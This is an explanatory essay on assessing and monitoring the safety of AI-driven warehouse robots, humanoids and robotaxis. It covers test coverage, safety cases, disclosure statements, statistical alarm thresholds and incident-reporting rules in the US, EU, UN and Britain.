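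Workers can also supply information that the manufacturer lacks. If a night-shift cleaner reads in the instructions that the training data contained few people in yellow, they can point out that the cleaning contractor's staff wear yellow. Nobody else may know both facts. A notice that only announces the robot's arrival would not prompt the cleaner to mention the uniforms, so the employer has to share the details before the robot starts work. The employer also needs a way to stop or restrict the robot when somebody spots a mismatch.

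The main danger of relying on disclosure is that it can shift blame to the injured person. In a US enforcement case, an employer can defend itself by proving that the worker broke an adequate safety rule, and that it had told workers about the rule, looked for violations and enforced it. A signed briefing sheet telling pickers never to crouch near a robot would support that defence, even if the lowest shelf is 20 centimetres off the floor. A court could still find the rule inadequate, but until then the picker would have to crouch or fail to do the job.

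European law is firmer on this point. Under the Framework Directive, a worker's own safety duties do not reduce the employer's responsibility. The union officials writing in Social Europe want the same principle to apply to AI, so that responsibility stays with those who design, make and deploy the machine. Employers can still tell pickers about the crouching problem, and also raise the stock to waist height so that nobody's safety depends on remembering the briefing.

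### People who never receive the instructions

Bystanders get very little of this information. The Machinery Regulation defines an "exposed person" as anyone in a machine's danger zone, but the instructions go to the user. A child who meets a delivery robot on the pavement sees at most a symbol on its side. The AI Act requires some deployers to inform people who are subject to a high-risk system, but that duty concerns systems that make or help make decisions about people, such as recruitment systems, and was not written for pedestrians in a robot's path.

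Machines can warn people directly, with lights, sounds or a display of where they are about to go. From January 2027, a machine that works unsupervised in the EU will need a suitable sound or light signal if a fault in its operation could endanger someone. This signal can help when the machine detects a failed brake or sensor, but if its neural network fails to recognise a child, the machine may detect no fault and so give no warning.

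## Public statements of what was tested

Pedestrians don't get a delivery robot's manual, but they could read a public statement of how its maker tested it. In such statements, makers often rely on one large number, such as "tested for a million hours". If the robots injured nobody in that time, the upper bound on their injury rate is about one injury per 333,000 hours.

That bound holds only if the robots spent all the hours working near people with the current software. Suppose they spent 900,000 of the hours in empty aisles at night, and five software versions each ran for a fifth of the rest. The current version then has 20,000 hours of work near people, and its upper bound is one injury per 6,700 hours, 50 times the original bound. Readers also need to know which incidents the maker left out. A maker that excludes every collision it blames on a worker could report zero injuries even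 if its robot hurts someone each month.

### Coverage and exposure

Test coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests exercised, so it depends on which situations count as relevant. Testers can measure it against a list of scenarios or against the whole operating domain, which includes combinations of conditions that nobody listed. Exposure instead counts hours or miles, even when they repeat the same situations.

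Suppose the warehouse robot's maker lists three encounters and stages each one 1,000 times with a dummy:

| Worker's posture | In the open | Partly behind a pallet |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1,000 trials | 1,000 trials |
| Crouching | 1,000 trials | None |

If the robot stops every time, the maker can truthfully report 100% coverage of its list and 3,000 successes. The tests included both crouching workers and pallets, but never a crouching worker behind a pallet. In the invented figures from the first section, that combination causes 20 times as many collisions as ordinary encounters with standing workers.

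A list of scenarios is more useful if developers also record how often each one occurs, as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* recommends. They can then estimate how much of the known risk their tests covered, but not how much risk comes from scenarios missing from the list.

Waymo tests against lists of this kind. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how the company identifies a set of scenarios for each operating domain, runs a candidate software release through them in simulation and measures collisions and serious injuries. The result therefore applies to a known software version. According to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), Waymo also looks at how often it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury to judge whether its list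 is complete. A falling discovery rate suggests that the list is closer to complete, but the rate can also fall because the cars keep driving the same streets.

### Voluntary self-assessments

Since 2017, NHTSA has invited US developers of driverless cars to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment. The agency expects a high-level summary that need not reveal intellectual property. Its index, *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment*, lists 26 companies, including Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla, and states that listing is not an endorsement. NHTSA has removed nine dead links, including the one to Uber's assessment. In its filing *Automated Driving Systems 2.0* (2025), NHTSA expected four new assessments, down from 20 in the previous filing.

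These documents mostly describe how a company approaches safety. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026* (2026), for example, explains that the company uses evidence from public roads, closed courses and simulation to decide whether to advance to a new driverless milestone. To judge the remaining risk, a reader would also need the results and the standard they had to meet.

In *Autonomous Car Developer Self-Assessment Fails and is Dangerous* (2017), the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog complained that Waymo's first report read "more like a marketing brochure", but conceded that Waymo was the only company to have published one. IIHS made a more useful criticism in comments that NHTSA summarised in 2025. It objected that the self-assessment format doesn't ask companies how they will share data for independent evaluation. Without such data, outsiders can't check even a detailed self-assessment.

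### California's disengagement reports and their replacement

California required companies testing driverless cars to report every disengagement, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. The last reports under this system, which California DMV (2026) released in February, cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025.

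Ranking companies by miles per disengagement can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one company's drivers take over whenever a cyclist comes close, which happens 100 times in 100,000 miles. Another company tells its drivers to wait until a collision is imminent, and they take over 10 times over the same distance. The second company's figure is ten times better, although its testing may be more dangerous. A company can also improve its figure by testing on emptier roads.

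The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It replaced them in new rules adopted on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. Companies now have to report that a test driver took over only if a malfunction or degraded performance kept the system from driving reliably. For cars without a driver, companies report "immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. These reports cover some of the blocked streets that crash figures omit. Companies also report collisions, hard braking and miles driven, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

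The new measures are better, but companies can still game them. Someone has to decide whether a takeover followed a system failure or was only a precaution. Counting hard braking also gives companies a reason to make their cars brake less readily, and Uber's one-second pause before braking shows how dangerous this can be. Regulators can reduce this problem by reading the braking figures alongside the collision reports.

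California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. The company must spread these miles throughout its intended operating domain. The distance is too short to establish a low injury rate. Even if nobody were injured in the 50,000 driverless miles, the upper bound on the rate would be 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. The mileage requirement also doesn't specify that one software version must drive the whole distance.

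### How a safety case works

The new California rules also require a safety case. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

The developer starts with a broad claim and divides it into smaller ones that evidence can support. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe in the mapped aisles of one building. That could depend on three smaller claims:

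- The scanner detects anyone standing or walking in the protective zone.
- The robot can stop before it reaches them.
- No load sticks out beyond the area the scanner protects.

The evidence might include detection trials, braking tests with a full load and records of load inspections. An assessor then looks for gaps in the argument. If the braking tests took place on dry concrete but cleaners wet the floor every night, the developer has to test on wet floors or keep the robot off them. The first claim also leaves out people lying on the floor, so the main claim needs either another supporting claim or a narrower scope.

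UL 4600 contains criteria for judging whether a safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. It requires some documents, such as a hazard log, but lets companies choose their overall design process. It also lists topics to consider. UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes these lists as non-exhaustive and the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

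UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both conform to it while accepting very different injury rates. Conformance requires both a self-assessment and an independent one, but under the first edition the independent assessor could be a company employee, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

People who write a safety case set out to show that a system is safe, so they may collect mainly favourable evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges this known weakness and describes Waymo's response. The company checks the logic of the argument from the top down, the evidence from the bottom up, and then whether staff follow the written procedures. The team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and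 another internal reviewer looks for bias. These are sensible precautions, but everyone involved works for Waymo. The paper is also, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper", so readers can't use it to check the safety case itself.

### What Waymo discloses about approving new software

The 2025 paper by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues sets out twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve new software, including predicted collision rates, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity and improper stops. Waymo weighs them together by judgement because it doesn't think it can yet combine all the risks into a single number.

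The paper leaves out numerical targets, and one criterion has an "X" where a percentage would go. Waymo has explained elsewhere how it sets some of its targets, but outsiders who know what it measures often still don't know what result would stop a release.

Some of the missing results would be very informative. In collision tests, Waymo grades scenarios in groups, so a result better than the benchmark in one scenario may offset a worse result in another. Readers would need the individual failures as well as the group score. The criteria for compliance with road rules include measures such as the success rate per encounter. Outsiders needed a figure like this to tell whether Waymo's software update had made its cars safer around stopped school buses.

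When Waymo approves a release, it also limits the fleet's total mileage, divides the mileage among cities and introduces the software gradually. A mileage limit reduces the number of people a fault can hurt before Waymo notices it, but not the risk per mile, which is what matters to someone crossing in front of a car.

### Who sees the evidence

In November 2025, Waymo announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes (Waymo, 2025). The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote operations, and they confirmed that both programmes followed industry guidance. Two months later, a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo vehicle that a school bus in Austin had no active signals. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, which examined procedures. But Waymo's announcement gave no error rate for remote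 assistants, so readers could not tell how often to expect such mistakes.

California regulators receive a "comprehensive description" of a company's safety case. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists 14 core elements that it must address, including the operating domain, testing, remote assistance and the response to crashes. Companies don't have to submit all the supporting evidence, which the DMV says may be highly technical and voluminous. The agency can ask for more information and consult outside experts, so the quality of its review will depend partly on how often it does so.

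The public may see much less of a safety case than the regulator does. In 2022, a California court allowed Waymo to keep parts of an earlier permit application secret, according to Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret*.

Waymo itself has supported compulsory safety cases, proposing in 2021 that federal regulation begin by having manufacturers certify their own. California's system is stricter because the DMV reviews the description before it issues a permit. A reasonable next step would be to publish a short summary of the results and give regulators access to the full evidence. This would still protect most commercial secrets.

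### Robotaxi operators and humanoid makers

Rules for driverless cars don't cover humanoids, so outsiders have much less to work with. The table compares Waymo in California with Figure AI, the humanoid maker whose former safety head is suing it:

| Item | Waymo | Figure AI |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Must report miles; also publishes them by city | No equivalent duty to report robot-hours |
| Injuries | Must report crashes to NHTSA | Employers report severe injuries, but the form has no field for the type of software |
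| Software version | Must give the DMV the version in each test vehicle | No equivalent duty |
| Safety case | Must describe it to the DMV; publishes its method | No equivalent duty |
| Test results | Publishes some; omits many targets | Alleged impact results emerged in a lawsuit |

A humanoid maker could publish most of this voluntarily. A small test that is clearly described can be more informative than a large number with no description. The Siemens engineers who tested a Unitree G1, for example, reported the number of trials and what they had not yet measured, so readers can calculate an upper bound.

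Developers of AI models often publish a model card, a short document about a model's training data, intended uses and test results. For robot models, the published results mostly concern task success, as in the laboratory trials described earlier. A useful card would also name the robots and grippers used in testing and describe how the model behaved when someone came close to the robot.

Even a good model card can't establish that a particular robot is safe. Somebody could take a model tested on a 3-kilogram arm and install it in a much heavier humanoid. The same mistaken movement could cause a far worse injury, so whoever builds the complete robot has to repeat the tests on it.

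### Scoring the documents

Researchers have begun to score what AI developers disclose. The two audits described here cover general AI models rather than robots. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) divides a model's documentation into eight sections and 23 subsections and gives each a weight. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the score, critical risk for 20% and model data for 15%. Weighting makes sense because a missing safety test matters more than a missing release date, but a document that omitted both the safety evaluation and critical risk sections could still score 55%. A robot scorecard should therefore make some disclosures mandatory, such as injuries and hours of use, so that other disclosures can't offset their absence.

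*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety commitments of 12 AI companies. Scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, followed in the published examples by OpenAI at 64% and Google DeepMind at 43%. The scores measured what companies had promised to disclose, not whether they kept those promises or whether their models are safe.

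All 12 companies scored zero for committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The same commitment from robot makers would be valuable. Suppose a maker hires five laboratories to run separate zero-failure tests at 95% confidence and can suppress any of the results. A robot exactly at the acceptable limit has a 5% chance of passing each test but a 23% chance of passing at least one. If the maker publishes only a pass, readers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is. Registering each test in advance would prevent this.

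### A model statement for a warehouse robot

A statement that avoids these problems can fit in a paragraph. With invented figures, it might read:

> From 1 to 30 November 2026, 100 robots running software version 4.2 worked 60,000 robot-hours at two warehouses, on dry floors in mapped aisles, at up to 1.5 metres per second. They caused no serious injuries and one minor injury, a bruised ankle. On 38 occasions, the scanner stopped a robot less than 50 centimetres from a person. If conditions stay the same, the serious injury rate is at most one per 20,000 robot-hours at 95% confidence. This does not show that we meet our limit of one per 10 million. In 200 staged encounters with a dummy crouching behind a pallet, the camera missed the dummy 31 times, but the scanner stopped the robot every time. We have not tested wet floors, loading docks, overhanging loads, children, or people lying against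 the robot. This statement expires on 31 May 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the software, the sensors or the protective zone.

The untested conditions may be the most useful part of such a statement for an employer. Exponent (2026) gives the example of a robot that its maker has validated for mapped warehouse aisles but not for loading docks or construction sites. A manager who reads the maker's statement can keep the robot away from the dock without understanding how its neural network works.

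The expiry clause is a problem for makers that retrain their robots every month, because each statement would expire as soon as it appeared. If a maker kept the same version for a year and it caused no serious injuries, the upper bound would fall to about one serious injury per 240,000 hours. But the maker would also have to delay improvements, including fixes for known dangers. It could install urgent fixes at once and save other changes for a yearly release if it issued a new statement after each change.

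### Objections to publishing

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for companies to withhold hours, injuries and untested conditions, which reveal little about how the software works. Waymo, for example, already publishes its mileage by city. Companies do have good reason to protect source code, detailed designs and perhaps some test scenarios. The risk of lawsuits may be a stronger motive to hide a weakness, but it is also a reason for regulators to require disclosure.

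Makers can also game the numbers. If a statement counts only near misses in which the scanner stopped the robot, it omits those in which the scanner failed to detect someone. A maker could lower its injury rate by adding thousands of hours in empty aisles. Regulators or standards bodies could set the definitions in advance, require makers to count only hours near people, and have an outsider check a sample of the logs. These measures wouldn't prevent all gaming, but they would make it easier to detect.

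Another objection is that precise figures create false reassurance, because a reader may remember "no serious injuries" and forget the upper bound. It helps to express the bound as the number of people who could be injured. For the 100 warehouse robots, one serious injury per 20,000 hours would mean three a month, so the test can't rule out a rate that no employer would accept. That figure might alarm some readers unnecessarily, since the separate scanner is a good reason to expect a much lower rate. The statement should also give the evidence for the scanner, as the model statement does with its 200 staged encounters.

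Headlines are more likely to mislead than full statements, so a claim about safety needs to name the outcome measured. Waymo has described its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026). Waymo's latest figures are very good, but they support that claim for crashes with serious injuries and not for all crashes with injuries. Crashes with serious injuries are about 19 times less frequent than for human drivers, while crashes with any injury are about 5.6 times less frequent.

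Axios also reports that companies use inconsistent methods, so there is no common standard for comparing their safety claims. An industry consortium, AVSC (2024), has published a list of core safety topics for developers to explain, which makes their documents easier to compare, but the numbers still depend on where the machines work. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet with 1.5 such crashes per million miles would be 23% below the human rate in Phoenix and 78% below it in San Francisco. Companies can partly account for these differences by publishing a local benchmark beside their own rate.

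Warehouse robots have no such benchmark, so ranking them by injury rate alone would be a mistake. A buyer can still compare each maker's statement of what it tested with the conditions in the buyer's own building. If the aisles are wet every night and only one of two makers has tested its robot on wet floors, the buyer has a reason to prefer that maker.

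## Monitoring after deployment

Before releasing the warehouse robot, its maker might estimate that workers crouch behind pallets near each robot 20 times a year. A few months later, a review of sampled video puts the figure at 60. With the invented collision risks from the first section, the expected number of collisions rises from 0.021 to 0.061 a year per robot. The maker has learned, before anyone was hurt, that the risk is almost three times its estimate.

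Post-deployment monitoring is the collection and analysis of data on harm, near misses and behaviour once machines are in use. Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 requires car makers to define a process for it, which can include checking the residual-risk estimate made at release. Monitoring covers far more hours than any trial, and includes situations that nobody thought to test in advance. It can also reveal changes, such as in the pickers' habits or the condition of the brakes.

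### From an incident to a confirmed fix

A robot can log an event only if something triggers the log, such as a scanner stop, a sudden rise in motor current or a worker pressing a button. A robot that runs over somebody's foot without detecting the contact does not log it. Workers therefore need a way to report incidents that doesn't depend on the robot, and a delivery robot needs a phone number on its side that passers-by can call.

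Robots usually overwrite their recordings, so a trigger has to save the footage and data from the seconds before and after an event. A useful record includes the camera images, what the network detected, the commands it issued, how the brakes responded and the software version. Investigators could reconstruct the Uber crash in detail because the car had kept these kinds of records.

The next step is to rank events by the injury they could have caused, rather than the injury they did cause. A robot that bruises an ankle at crawling speed may matter less than one that stops a hand's width from a crouching worker's head after its camera failed to detect the worker at all. For each event, the reviewer should ask what would have happened if the person had been slightly closer or the floor slightly wetter.

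Finding the cause of a failure is harder when one network handles the whole task, from perception to decisions. Japan raised this problem with such "end-to-end" driving systems in an October 2026 paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules. Japan is concerned that investigators can see little of how the model reaches a decision and may struggle to reproduce a failure or trace its root cause. They can still replay the scene and change the lighting or the person's clothing or posture, one at a time, until the network detects the person. This can reveal which conditions are dangerous even if nobody can explain how the network works internally.

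The deployer shouldn't wait for a retrained network when it can close the aisle or lower the robots' speed the same day. Some events need no fix. One proposal for guidance on the UN's new driving rules, also on GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence but let them close a case without making every correction they had identified. That is reasonable for a scratched bumper, provided the manufacturer records its reasons, because a tenth similar scratch might change the decision. Faults that affect a whole fleet, like the one that stopped Apollo Go's cars across Wuhan, need separate planning. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for such failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

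The last step is to confirm that the fix worked, which can take longer than making it. Suppose the camera missed a crouching worker six times in 60,000 robot-hours, or once per 10,000 hours. After the fix, the robots have to work 30,000 hours without a miss before the maker can claim with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all. Showing that it has fallen to a tenth of the old rate takes 300,000 hours without a miss. The maker also has to count how often the robots meet crouching workers, since a month without misses may only mean that nobody restocked the lower shelves. Outsiders could not judge whether Waymo's school-bus recall had worked because nobody had published how often its cars met school buses. Repeating the staged encounters with a dummy is much quicker, but it covers only known situations.

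### Early-warning measures

Injuries are too rare to give a prompt warning, so operators also count more frequent events, such as near misses, hard stops and departures from the operating domain. A common measure of a near miss is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. A robot 1.5 metres from a person and approaching at 1.5 metres per second has a time to collision of one second.

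The European Commission presented some evidence for such measures in October 2026. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, researchers tested how well each one separated crashes from normal driving in SHRP2, a large collection of recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. If one crash and one stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the crash would rank as riskier 88% of the time by distance to the vehicle ahead and 83% of the time by time to collision, compared with 50% by chance.

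A score of 88% is good, but crashes are so rare that most warnings would still be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80% of crashes and 20% of normal stretches, which is roughly what that score allows, and that one stretch in 100,000 ends in a crash. For every crash it flagged, it would also flag about 25,000 stretches without one. The indicator is therefore much more useful for comparing fleets or software versions than for judging a single event.

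The study also doesn't show that near misses predict injuries. To show that, researchers would need to find that sites or software versions with more near misses later have more injuries. Public data on workplace robots are too sparse for this, and results from human drivers may not carry over to neural networks, which can fail without a near miss first.

Hard stops are also difficult to interpret. If they double after an update, the new network may be detecting people too late, or the robot may be stopping for people it would previously have nearly hit. A better measure for the warehouse robot is how often its scanner stops it for someone the camera network failed to detect. Each of these stops reveals a missed detection without an injury, although the measure leaves out people whom both systems fail to detect.

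The maker's tests don't cover the hours a robot spends outside its operating domain, for example on a wet floor. As those hours increase, less of the safety evidence applies, even though the robot may come to no harm. Guidance for the UN rules is due to include examples of cars operating outside their domain and ways to measure it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of GID for post-deployment provisions, including ISMR*.

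### How many events an alarm needs

Suppose a fleet normally causes 10 minor injuries a year, and its operator investigates if the count reaches 16. If the injury rate has not changed, the count will still reach 16 by chance in about 5% of years. If the rate doubles, the count will reach 16 in about 84% of years.

A fleet a tenth the size expects one injury a year. An alarm at three would be false in 8% of years, so the operator sets it at four. The table compares both fleets with the 38 scanner stops a month in the model statement from the previous section:

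| Events normally expected | Alarm at | False alarms | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 injuries a year | 16 | 5% of years | 84% |
| 1 injury a year | 4 | 2% of years | 14% |
| 38 scanner stops a month | 49 | 5% of months | Over 99.9% |

The small operator would miss a doubling of its injury rate in six years out of seven. If ten such operators pooled their reports, they would have the same 84% chance as the large fleet of noticing a problem that affected all of them, such as a bad update from the robots' maker. Ten separate alarms are a poor substitute for pooling, because at least one would go off falsely in about 17% of years.

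Pooling can also hide a local problem. If the rate doubles at only one of the ten sites, the combined total rises from 10 expected injuries to 11, and the pooled alarm goes off in only 9% of years, compared with 14% for an alarm based on that site alone. Each report therefore needs to include the site, robot model and software version, so that analysts can group the injuries in different ways. But every extra grouping creates another chance of a false alarm.

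An annual count may also leave a problem that starts in January unnoticed until the autumn. Checking every month with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms. For the larger fleet, an alarm set at three injuries in any month would go off falsely in about 5% of months, so nearly half of all years would have at least one false alarm.

Sequential methods allow continuous checking without this problem. One version compares how well two explanations fit the data, namely that the rate is still 10 a year and that it has doubled to 20. After n injuries in t years, the ratio of the two probabilities is

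L = 2^n × e^(−10t)

L starts at 1. Each injury doubles it, and each month without an injury reduces it by 57%. If the injury rate has not changed, the average value of L stays at 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance that L ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check L every day for years, treating 20 as the alarm level, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

With an alarm at L = 20, the operator would act after 8 injuries in the first three months, 12 in the first six or 19 in the first year. The year-end figure is higher than the 16 in the annual test because this method also lets the operator stop early. If the injury rate doubled at the start, the alarm would take about ten months on average, or more than eight years for the small fleet. For the scanner stops, the same method would detect a doubling in about a week.

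The formula needs an adjustment if the problem starts some time after monitoring begins. After two normal years with 20 injuries, L would be about 0.002, and it would take a long time to reach 20 after a dangerous update. Operators can shorten this delay by resetting L to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the method into a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. The chart will eventually give a false alarm, so its designer chooses the threshold according to how many years should normally pass between false alarms. Operators of a growing fleet should also measure t in robot-hours rather than years, or the alarm will go off simply because there are more robots.

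The scanner measure is most useful in the first weeks after an update, when earlier injury data are a limited guide to the new version and new injury counts cannot yet show a change in risk.

### Reporting rules for vehicles and AI systems

The main rules differ widely in what they require and in whether they apply yet:

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Who can restrict operation |
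|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal crash-reporting order (in force) | A crash with the driving system engaged at the time or up to 30 seconds before | Five days for serious cases; otherwise the 15th of the next month | NHTSA and, with redactions, the public | NHTSA through recalls; states through permits |
| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (in practice from December 2027) | A serious incident linked to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | The same authority |
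| ISO 21448 (a standard, not a law) | Set by the manufacturer | None | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | A serious occurrence, plus regular reports on the fleet | Short-term and periodic reports | Approval authority | Approval authority and national governments |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (partly in force) | Left to secondary legislation | Left to secondary legislation | Transport ministers | Transport ministers |

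The US order has the longest record. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, gives a company five days to report a crash if somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag deploys. For driverless cars, the same applies if a vehicle is towed away. Monthly reports cover less serious crashes with property damage, mainly those in which the damage exceeds $1,000 or the driverless car hit something. The deadline runs from when the company hears of the crash, even if the source is a news story or an unproven allegation. Late or false reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

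The order's definition of a crash usefully includes collisions that a car contributed to without being hit, such as the freeway crash behind a stopped Waymo that Waymo's own comparison leaves out. But the order doesn't require a report when a car illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone.

NHTSA reviewed the order in 2026 and left it unchanged. Most commenters supported an extension, and Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* called mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses, mileage or independent checks of the reports. It said that the order exists to give early warning of defects rather than to compare companies, and that more data would add to their burden. The agency can still ask for mileage during an investigation,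 and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

The reporting burden is a reasonable objection to requiring near-miss reports, which could run to thousands a month, but a weak objection to requiring mileage reports. NHTSA expects 67 companies to report driverless crashes and estimates two hours of work per crash report. If each company also spent two hours a month reporting its miles, the total burden would rise by about 8%. The public could then calculate crash rates for every operator instead of only for Waymo, and the Insurance Institute's complaint about the data would be much weaker.

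Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Outsiders most need these items to tell whether an update or unfamiliar conditions contributed to the crash.

The UN rules are not yet in force. Countries approved them on 24 June 2026 in separate votes under two international agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Under the older agreement, whose members include the European Union, Britain and Japan, the rules become Regulation No. 185. The Secretary-General received the draft regulation on 28 July, and it will count as adopted unless enough countries object within six months (United Nations, 2026). Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the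 other agreement. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country under that agreement then starts its own process for bringing the rules into national law.

Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). If monitoring is poor, regulators will have few fixed tests to fall back on. Manufacturers and authorities will also need to interpret the rules the same way, which is one aim of a guidance document that GlobalAutoRegs lists for the forum's November session.

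A self-driving car that can't continue is supposed to reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop, and its manufacturer has to report a failure to do so. But the reporting rules don't require a report when the car stops successfully in an unsafe place, according to the rationale for a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Annex 3-Failure to achieve an MRC* (2026). If a robotaxi came to a controlled stop in a freeway lane, the event could therefore go unreported unless an injury or other serious result followed, and regulators would miss a possible warning of such an injury.

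Car makers think the UN triggers are too broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), their US trade association, supports the rules overall but objects that "medical attention" could include someone who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. It also notes that minor sensor damage can make a driverless car undrivable, so a tow-away may be a poor measure of safety. It prefers the thresholds in the US order, partly to avoid reporting the same crash twice. Common thresholds would also let analysts pool data from several countries.

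The AI Act looks stricter but will cover few physical robots. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, even if the system causes them only indirectly. A provider must also tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect the investigation, which matters when a maker can update a robot overnight. But the act's high-risk rules do not apply directly to factory robots or driverless cars. For robots that are medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical-device law already covers injuries. The two articles may therefore apply mainly to software that assigns work, for instance if it repeatedly sends warehouse pickers into the path of robots.

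The British act requires ministers to assess how authorised driverless vehicles perform against published safety principles and to report on it every year. They can require police forces and local authorities to report incidents, so they don't depend entirely on companies for information. Inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, and a company that gives false or misleading safety information may be committing a crime. Ministers can also suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. As written, this is the most complete of the five systems, but in 2025 the government planned to have it fully running only in the second half of 2027, and much depends on regulations that will set which events must be reported.

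Permission to sell a vehicle is separate from permission to run a service with it. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, let member states regulate how these vehicles operate in traffic. A city or national government may therefore be able to stop a service even if the vehicle is still approved.

### Robots at work and at home

No comparable system exists for workplace robots. US employers must report a death to OSHA within eight hours and the severe injuries described earlier within 24 hours, but they don't have to tell the robot's maker. If robots of the same model bruise one worker in each of 30 warehouses, each employer may treat its case as an isolated accident.

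Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer must inform the authorities and correct the problem if it has reason to believe its machine presents a risk. It has to investigate complaints and test samples of its machines only when it considers the risk great enough. The regulation sets no general duty to record how many hours robots operate or how many near misses occur, so a manufacturer can collect little data and therefore have less reason to believe its machine presents a risk.

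Household robots come under consumer law. A US manufacturer must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard. In the EU, manufacturers must report without undue delay any accident that causes death or serious harm to health. But if a robot knocks over a toddler without seriously hurting them, the only record may be a customer-support message, and the parents may not know whether such falls are rare or common.

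Makers are in the best position to fill this gap, because many of their robots already send data back for maintenance. Every month, a maker could compile the figures in the model statement for all its customers combined and apply the alarms described above. An industry body or insurer would have to combine figures from different makers, because a sensor that several of them buy from one supplier could fail in all their robots.

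### Exposure, privacy and self-reporting

The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that people get hurt while the evidence accumulates. Staged release reduces this harm, mainly because fewer robots are running during any delay in halting a faulty version. Suppose a faulty version seriously injures someone every 5,000 robot-hours, and it takes five days to go from the first injury to a halt. In those five days, a thousand robots working 20 hours a day would injure about 20 more people, compared with an expected 0.4 for twenty robots working the same hours.

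How fast the fleet should grow depends on how much harm people are willing to risk at each stage. After T hours without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/T per hour, so another T hours could cause up to three serious injuries on average. An operator that doubles its total hours at every stage runs this risk each time. One that adds only 10% could cause up to 0.3 injuries per stage, but needs 77 stages instead of 11 to get from 20,000 hours to 30 million. If the machine causes fewer injuries than what it replaces, as Waymo's cars appear to, slower growth also means more injuries overall. Fast expansion is therefore easier to defend for a machine with strong evidence of safety than for a new humanoid.

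Passers-by haven't agreed to take part in a staged release, but operators can at least start by using the robot among trained adults who know about it, and wait for better evidence before sending it past a school.

Monitoring cameras also record people who never agreed to be filmed. Car makers have raised this concern about the UN rules, and it is stronger in a warehouse, where a manager could use safety footage to check how fast somebody works. Workers who expect that have a reason to cover cameras and keep quiet about near misses. Employers can reduce the problem by agreeing in writing not to use the footage for discipline or performance reviews, and by deleting it after a fixed period.

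Safety monitoring needs little video. If the 100 warehouse robots save 15 seconds of video around each of their 38 scanner stops a month, they keep less than ten minutes out of 60,000 robot-hours. The maker also needs some random footage to find people whom both the camera network and the scanner missed. One minute per robot per day would add 50 hours a month, less than 0.1% of the robot-hours. Software on the robot could blur faces before saving the footage.

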